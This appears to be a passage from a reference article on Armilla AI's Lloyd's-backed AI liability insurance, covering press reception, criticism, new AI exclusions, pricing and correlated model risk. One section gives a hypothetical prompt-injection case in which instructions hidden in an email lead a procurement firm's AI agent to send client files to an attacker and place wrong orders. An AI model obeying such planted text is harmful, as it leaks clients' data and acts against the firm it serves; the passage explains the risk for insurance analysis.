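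In the Law.com article, Levine went further and advised even companies that already have AI policies to "look first" to their older ones. Those policies typically cover every cause of loss that they don't exclude, so they may pay without anyone having to prove what the AI did. Hunton is well known for representing policyholders, which helps explain the emphasis, but the advice is sound wherever the older policies have no AI exclusion. Ramakrishnan accepted part of the point, telling Hemmadi that many businesses already had partial cover. The spread of AI exclusions from late 2025 strengthened Armilla's argument.

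Browne Jacobson, a British law firm that advises on insurance, read the policy narrowly, as cover for model drift, including drift caused by updates. It called the product "important and exciting" but warned that it would cover "by no means all" chatbot errors. The firm thought the product's success would depend on careful underwriting and policy drafting. Its reading fits the Financial Times' account, which may have been its source.

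### Press coverage and repetition

Articles about the launch involved less examination of the policy than their number suggests. Two in the trade publication Reinsurance News, *Chaucer and Armilla launch new AI liability insurance product* (Musselwhite, 2025) and *Armilla reveals purpose-built AI liability insurance amid rising legal and regulatory pressures* (Mixides, 2025), closely followed the two companies' press releases. Insurance Journal repeated Chaucer's almost word for word. *Lloyd’s of London Will Be Responsible for Your Chatbot* (2025), a post on the blog One Foot Tsunami, responded to the policy with a sarcastic "Problem solved" and complained that every source its author had found besides the Financial Times was "press release rehashings".

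Technology and business sites mostly retold the Financial Times report. PYMNTS's *Insurers Begin Covering AI Mishap-Related Losses* clearly credited the newspaper. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* and Floyd March's *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond* (2025) both reported that the AI's performance would have to fall "significantly" below expectations, a word that isn't in the Financial Times report. The contract may well require a significant fall, but these two articles are not good evidence for it.

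Lauren Nickerson, a lawyer at Torys, told Hemmadi of The Logic that courts had not settled whether a model's maker or the company using it is responsible for the model's mistakes. This affects the value of the policy, because a company that isn't liable needs cover only for its defence costs. Grant Worden, a partner at the same firm, called insurance "a bit of a safety blanket" and said clients should also negotiate protection from their technology suppliers. Ramakrishnan said business had been brisk in the two weeks since the launch, but the article has no sales figures.

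Even articles with independent interviews could mix up the warranty and the liability policy. *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), written for an association of risk professionals, quoted Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners. He praised a product that would pay without the customer having to sue the technology provider, which describes the warranty rather than the liability policy. Jim Olsen of the software company ModelOp called the idea novel, "but it's still early", and asked who would be legally responsible for an AI's errors.

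### The critics

Few named critics addressed Armilla's policy directly. Gross (2025), in *Affirmative AI Coverage Challenges Specialty Insurance Lines*, called the new AI policies from small and large insurers "a divisive bet". Most of the detailed criticism concerns AI insurance in general, and some of it applies to Armilla's policy.

One dispute is over pricing. In the Law.com article, Thomas Faulconer, a former insurance executive who teaches insurance at Butler University, compared AI cover with early cyber insurance. Just as cyber insurers were becoming confident in their prices, ransomware caused losses they hadn't fully anticipated. Cover became hard to get and then expensive, and Faulconer expected AI insurance to follow a similar path. Armilla says it doesn't need years of claims data. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025), Ramakrishnan said the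 company can examine a model and "project out the probability of that model failing".

Armilla's argument is strongest on the chance of failure, since testers can put thousands of questions to a chatbot but can't repeatedly test a house for fire. Trout (2026) makes much the same point about AI insurance generally in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a competitor of Armilla, so both firms have an interest in the argument. But a liability insurer also needs to know how many people will sue after a failure and how much courts will award them, and testing a model reveals little about either.

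Loeber doubted that the market would be large, because companies might avoid the most dangerous uses of AI or keep people in charge of them, and many software firms already use their contracts to pass liability to customers. Loeber also suggested that anyone very good at evaluating AI would probably do better to sell only evaluations. Armilla had started out doing that, but was betting on the opposite view when it moved into insurance.

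Of Loeber's objections, the most serious for this policy is that many insured products depend on the same few language models. If a new version of one model is worse, many clients' chatbots could perform worse at the same time. Because the policy pays only when performance declines, insurers avoid covering ordinary errors, which are mostly spread among unrelated clients, but still cover the kind of failure most likely to hit many clients at once.

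Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments. Trout, the lead author, is from AIUC, but the group also includes people from other insurers and universities. They call the AI policies then on sale "expensive, supply-constrained, and often narrow in scope". They recommend that insurers protect themselves, at least for now, by excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying language model. For a company whose chatbot runs on another company's model, that exclusion could remove much of the cover for declining performance. Neither Chaucer nor Armilla mentioned such an exclusion at the launch.

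## Wider cover and new AI exclusions, late 2025–2026

Armilla's main sales argument in 2025 was that older policies might not cover AI failures. Some insurers soon began writing explicit AI exclusions. The newsletter aicentral reports in *The coverage gap* that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American each asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately.

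ISO, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the wording on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026, it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The widest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the form defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, said that more companies were asking regulators for permission to use the forms, but that nobody yet knew how broadly insurers would apply them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

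These forms overlap with Armilla's cover less than Armilla implies in its marketing. A general liability policy pays mainly for injury and damage. A bank that loses money because a model misjudged borrowers has suffered neither, so its claim would normally fall under the model supplier's E&O policy. A model that only predicts defaults may not count as generative AI anyway. The new forms matter more to a company whose chatbot defames somebody.

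Exclusions in other policies could help Armilla more. In *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick describes "absolute" AI exclusions in policies that protect directors and in those that cover employment disputes, and reports that some E&O insurers now decline liability for AI output. A rejected job applicant who blames an AI hiring tool would usually bring an employment claim, and an absolute exclusion could leave the employer without cover. Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now.

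Armilla has many competitors in AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists standalone policies from Munich Re, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker. AIUC and Testudo also sell them. But Fenwick describes AI-specific products as still at an early stage and not widely adopted.

### The January 2026 policy

On 21 January 2026 Armilla announced a broader liability policy with a limit of up to US$25 million per organisation, compared with the US$15 million reported in 2025. This is an aggregate limit, the most the insurers will pay one client for all claims in the policy period. The announcement's headline, "Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M" (Armilla, 2026), refers to this limit, not to money from investors.

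The policy has six heads of cover, or kinds of claim that it names. Armilla described them somewhat differently on its website in November.

| Head of cover | Announcement, January 2026 | Website, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Third parties' financial losses from hallucinations, inaccuracies, drift or "measurable underperformance" | Third parties' financial losses from errors, inaccurate outputs and hallucinations |
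| Model output | Harmful or misleading output, such as defamation or exposed trade secrets | Much the same |
| Agent failures | Wrong decisions, improper use of tools, escalation errors | Agents' actions, including wrong decisions and failures to escalate |
| Privacy and data leakage without a breach | Claims and investigations over unintended disclosures | The same |
| Property damage | Damage caused by AI-enabled automation, generative AI and agents | Damage caused by "an underperforming AI system" |
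| Regulatory violations | Defence costs and insurable fines under AI laws | Defence costs and fines for investigations into "AI underperformance" |

Neither list mentions bodily injury. Armilla announced that the policy now included "traditional General Liability coverages", which would normally cover injuries, so the contract may cover them. But a company that loses its injury cover through CG 40 47 can't tell from the lists whether Armilla's policy replaces it. Healthcare was among Armilla's priority sectors in January but is not among the sectors on its November site. Armilla gives no reason for the change.

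For many buyers, the limit is also smaller than it looks. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives a maximum of US$5 million per model, so a company that depends on one model can collect at most a fifth of the headline figure. Armilla doesn't explain how it counts models. Five chatbots that run on the same language model could count as five models or one, a difference of up to $20 million in cover. Legal costs also appear to count toward the limit, because Armilla's example payout includes both the settlement and "agreed defense costs" within it. If a company with $5 million in cover spent $1.5 million on lawyers, $3.5 million would remain for damages.

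The regulatory cover names two laws, the Colorado AI Act and the EU AI Act. Its value depends on which duties apply when an investigation starts, and Leung and colleagues note that the EU law phases in its requirements for high-risk systems. It also depends on whether local law allows a company to insure against a fine. The January text limited the cover to "insurable fines". The November text drops the word "insurable", but an insurer still can't pay a fine where the law forbids it.

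### Does the policy still depend on underperformance?

Armilla calls the new policy "all risks", which in insurance usually means a policy that covers any cause of loss it doesn't exclude. Such a policy would be much broader than the one the Financial Times described in 2025, which paid only if a model had performed below initial expectations.

Armilla's site gives scenarios both with and without a performance measurement. In one, a retailer's chatbot starts offering refunds that the retailer doesn't give, customers bring a class action, and the policy pays, with no mention of a measurement. In another, a procurement firm's agent is "scheduled with an order-accuracy Model Metric", falls below it, and places orders with the wrong suppliers. In a third, a loan model misclassifies applicants after its input data shifts, which is ordinary model drift.

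In the agent scenario, the capital letters in "Model Metric" suggest that the contract defines the term, and "scheduled" suggests that the policy lists a metric for the insured system. If every system has one, the retailer may be paid only because its chatbot also fell below a metric that the scenario doesn't mention. The word "starts" fits this reading because it implies that the chatbot used to answer correctly.

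At least some heads of cover therefore probably still depend on underperformance. Suppose the procurement agent must get 99% of orders right and gets 99.8% right, but one of its few mistakes costs a client $2 million. An all-risks policy in the usual sense would pay for that loss, but a policy that required the agent to miss its 99% target would not. Armilla warns that cover depends on the wording of the policy it issues, so a buyer should ask for written confirmation of whether such a loss would be covered.

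### Vanguard AI and mixed losses

If a company has separate cyber and AI policies, each insurer may expect the other to pay. In February 2026 Chaucer and Armilla launched Vanguard AI, a package meant to prevent this. Chaucer's policy covers cyber incidents and failures of technology services, with a limit of $10 million for cyber. Armilla's policy covers harm from AI behaviour "where no cyber event has occurred", with a limit of $25 million or more. If an incident involves both, rules agreed in advance divide the claim "by harm".

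Chaucer also benefits from the arrangement. In the announcement from Armilla (2026), Chaucer's head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, said the danger was AI exposure distorting "coverage lines it was never priced for". The announcement describes AI liability as "carved out" into the separate policy, so a client that buys the package may give up the argument that its ordinary E&O policy already covers AI mistakes.

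The difficult cases are attacks that manipulate an AI system through the text it reads. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email to a procurement firm, a technique called prompt injection. The firm's AI agent reads the email, sends client files to the attacker and orders goods from the wrong suppliers. Nobody stole a password, and the agent had permission to open every file. The leaked files cost the firm $6 million in claims, and the wrong orders cost $2 million.

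The table shows what each policy would pay before deductibles, assuming that the policy otherwise covers the harm and that Armilla's limit of $5 million per model applies.

| How the insurers treat the incident | Chaucer's policy | Armilla's policy | Left with the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is a cyber event | $8 million | $0 | $0 |
| None of it is a cyber event | $0 | $5 million | $3 million |
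| They split it by harm | $6 million | $2 million | $0 |

The split looks like the most natural result under Vanguard AI, and it fits what Leung and colleagues expect. They think prompt injection will remain mainly a cyber claim, with AI policies paying for what cyber wording does not cover, such as an agent's wrong decisions. They leave open whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access" under a cyber policy. Chaucer and Armilla have not published their allocation rules, so outsiders can't tell how they would answer that question.

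Chaucer backs both the AI and cyber policies, which should make disputes less likely. Disputes are still possible because Armilla also lists Axis Capital and Convex as backers of the AI cover, and moving a loss from one policy to the other would change how much those companies pay. A firm that buys its cyber policy elsewhere gets no agreed rules on how the two policies interact.

### Pricing without years of claims

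Ramakrishnan, who argues for pricing from tests instead of past claims, told Thaler that data from hundreds of systems indicate both the chance of failure and "what could be the consequential losses as a result".

The claim about losses is much harder to accept than the claim about failure. Suppose tests show a 2% chance each year that a model will fail badly enough to bring a lawsuit. The insurer should expect to pay $2,000 a year if such a lawsuit costs $100,000 on average, but $100,000 a year if it costs $5 million. The right premium therefore differs by a factor of 50 for the same test result.

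Underwriters can use Armilla's database of American lawsuits and enforcement actions to see which AI products attract lawsuits and why. The database records the type of system, the industry, the legal argument and the outcome. Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) reports 189 matters since 2012, although it also refers to an analysis of 200 cases from the same database. More than half of the cases Armilla analysed included allegations that a company had tested its model too little or made deceptive claims about the model's performance.

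The database is less useful for calculating a premium. It covers companies that were sued or investigated, but an insurer also needs to know how many similar companies had no trouble. It also misses many disputes that settle before anyone files a case. Only about ten cases (5%) concerned hallucinations or misrepresentations, too few to estimate what a typical chatbot error costs. The amounts at stake vary enormously. DoNotPay, which sold an AI legal service, paid a civil penalty of $193,000, while Armilla expects some corporate lawsuits to involve hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

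The figures also only weakly support Armilla's description of a "sustained surge" in litigation. Armilla counted 14 new filings in 2025 by mid-October, a pace of about 18 a year, compared with an average of about 14 a year since 2012. It notes that its 2025 data are incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

The white paper is more cautious than the sales argument. It acknowledges "the absence of historical data on AI-related failures, liabilities, and claims" and notes that courts usually rule on models that companies deployed years earlier. Armilla therefore uses lawsuits to learn what has gone wrong and tests to judge what might. Combining them is sensible, but neither measures the cost of an average claim.

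A low limit partly solves the problem. If Armilla's insurers can lose no more than $5 million on one client's model, they can price for the worst case without knowing the average loss. Their uncertainty then leaves the buyer with a higher premium or less cover.

### One fault, many claims

Policy limits protect an insurer from one very large claim, but less so from a hundred claims at once, which is a real possibility when many companies use the same language model.

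Suppose insurers cover 100 companies for $5 million each, and each company has a 2% chance a year of losing the full amount. The insurers should expect to pay an average of $10 million a year, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are unrelated, the insurers would pay more than $30 million less than once in 200 years on average. But if all 100 companies use the same model, and the losses come from a fault that has a 2% chance a year of affecting every one of them, the insurers would pay nothing in most years and $500 million about once in 50 years. Tests of each company's system could give identical results in the two cases.

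Leung and colleagues consider this the only problem on their list that is really new for insurance. In their comparison of threats and insurance products, three people independently coded each combination and settled disagreements by discussion. They used language models to help find sources and check consistency. A broad label such as "AI Model Error" could count as cover for a threat that it plausibly included. By this count, Armilla covered 30 threats, compared with 44 for AIUC, 41 for the cyber insurer Coalition, 22 for Testudo and 12 for Munich Re's performance cover.

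Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses spread across many policyholders at once. They argue that no client would accept a premium large enough to pay for the worst shared failure. They expect insurers to respond first with lower caps or exclusions for failures at a model's supplier. Some large users may also set up their own insurance pools.

They also cite a companion paper that examined 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found none that involved model drift, although seven products claimed to cover it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, and three products covered it. Drift is absent partly because a slow decline rarely makes the news, and a journalist would probably describe its result as a chatbot error. Even so, the public record is little help in pricing a policy that pays when performance declines.

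### Losses too large to insure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a public share offering on 26 October 2026. Its filing contained more than 90 pages of risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that its own insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also thought the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover such harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

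Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger in these filings, so the warning is not a forecast. But the filing also includes a loss that had already happened, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Nobody was injured in that dispute, yet the settlement was 60 times Armilla's highest coverage limit.

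Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes four policy interventions in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). They aim to help the United States develop a robust AI insurance market that speeds up the adoption of AI instead of slowing it. For the very largest losses, one option is a government backstop, in which the government pays part of the losses above some threshold, as it does in the United States for terrorism.

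Leung and colleagues think a backstop has the greatest capacity of the options they compared, but they expect it to arrive last. It also carries the highest risk of careless behaviour, because companies and insurers worry less about losses that taxpayers will cover. They recommend that private parties keep a share of each loss. No backstop could compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe, so insurance can help with that risk only by making it less likely.

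### Can insurance make AI safer?

Armilla believes insurance prevents harm as well as paying for it. Armilla's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* argues that cover "rewards prevention" when an insurer measures a system and sets the terms and price accordingly. A company that tests its chatbot before each update could pay less than one that doesn't. Trout, of AIUC, also thinks how this market develops will strongly affect how safe AI becomes.

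Cyber insurance is the closest precedent. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that cyber insurers question applicants at length about their safeguards and charge less when those are good. An AI insurer could do the same for agents. Leung and colleagues describe the danger of an agent that can read private data, receive content from strangers, and send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities would have prevented the leak at the procurement firm. An underwriter could require this as a condition of cover, though Leung and colleagues found no product that appeared to price the risk directly.

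The argument works best for losses that the insurer would have to pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $10 million a year in expected harm, so it is worth buying. But an insurer with a $5 million limit saves only $50,000 a year and has no reason to offer a larger discount than that. If a chatbot's worst plausible error costs $3 million, which is within the limit, the insurer would save the full amount by which any improvement reduces expected losses.

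Another problem with selective underwriting is that owners who are refused cover for a dangerous system can usually keep using it, unless a customer or the law requires insurance. The companies that build the largest models have the most control over shared faults, but a $25 million policy gives them little reason to change. Armilla's clients mostly buy or adapt those models and can't repair them. An insurer can reward these clients for keeping a second supplier ready, which would limit the damage from a fault.
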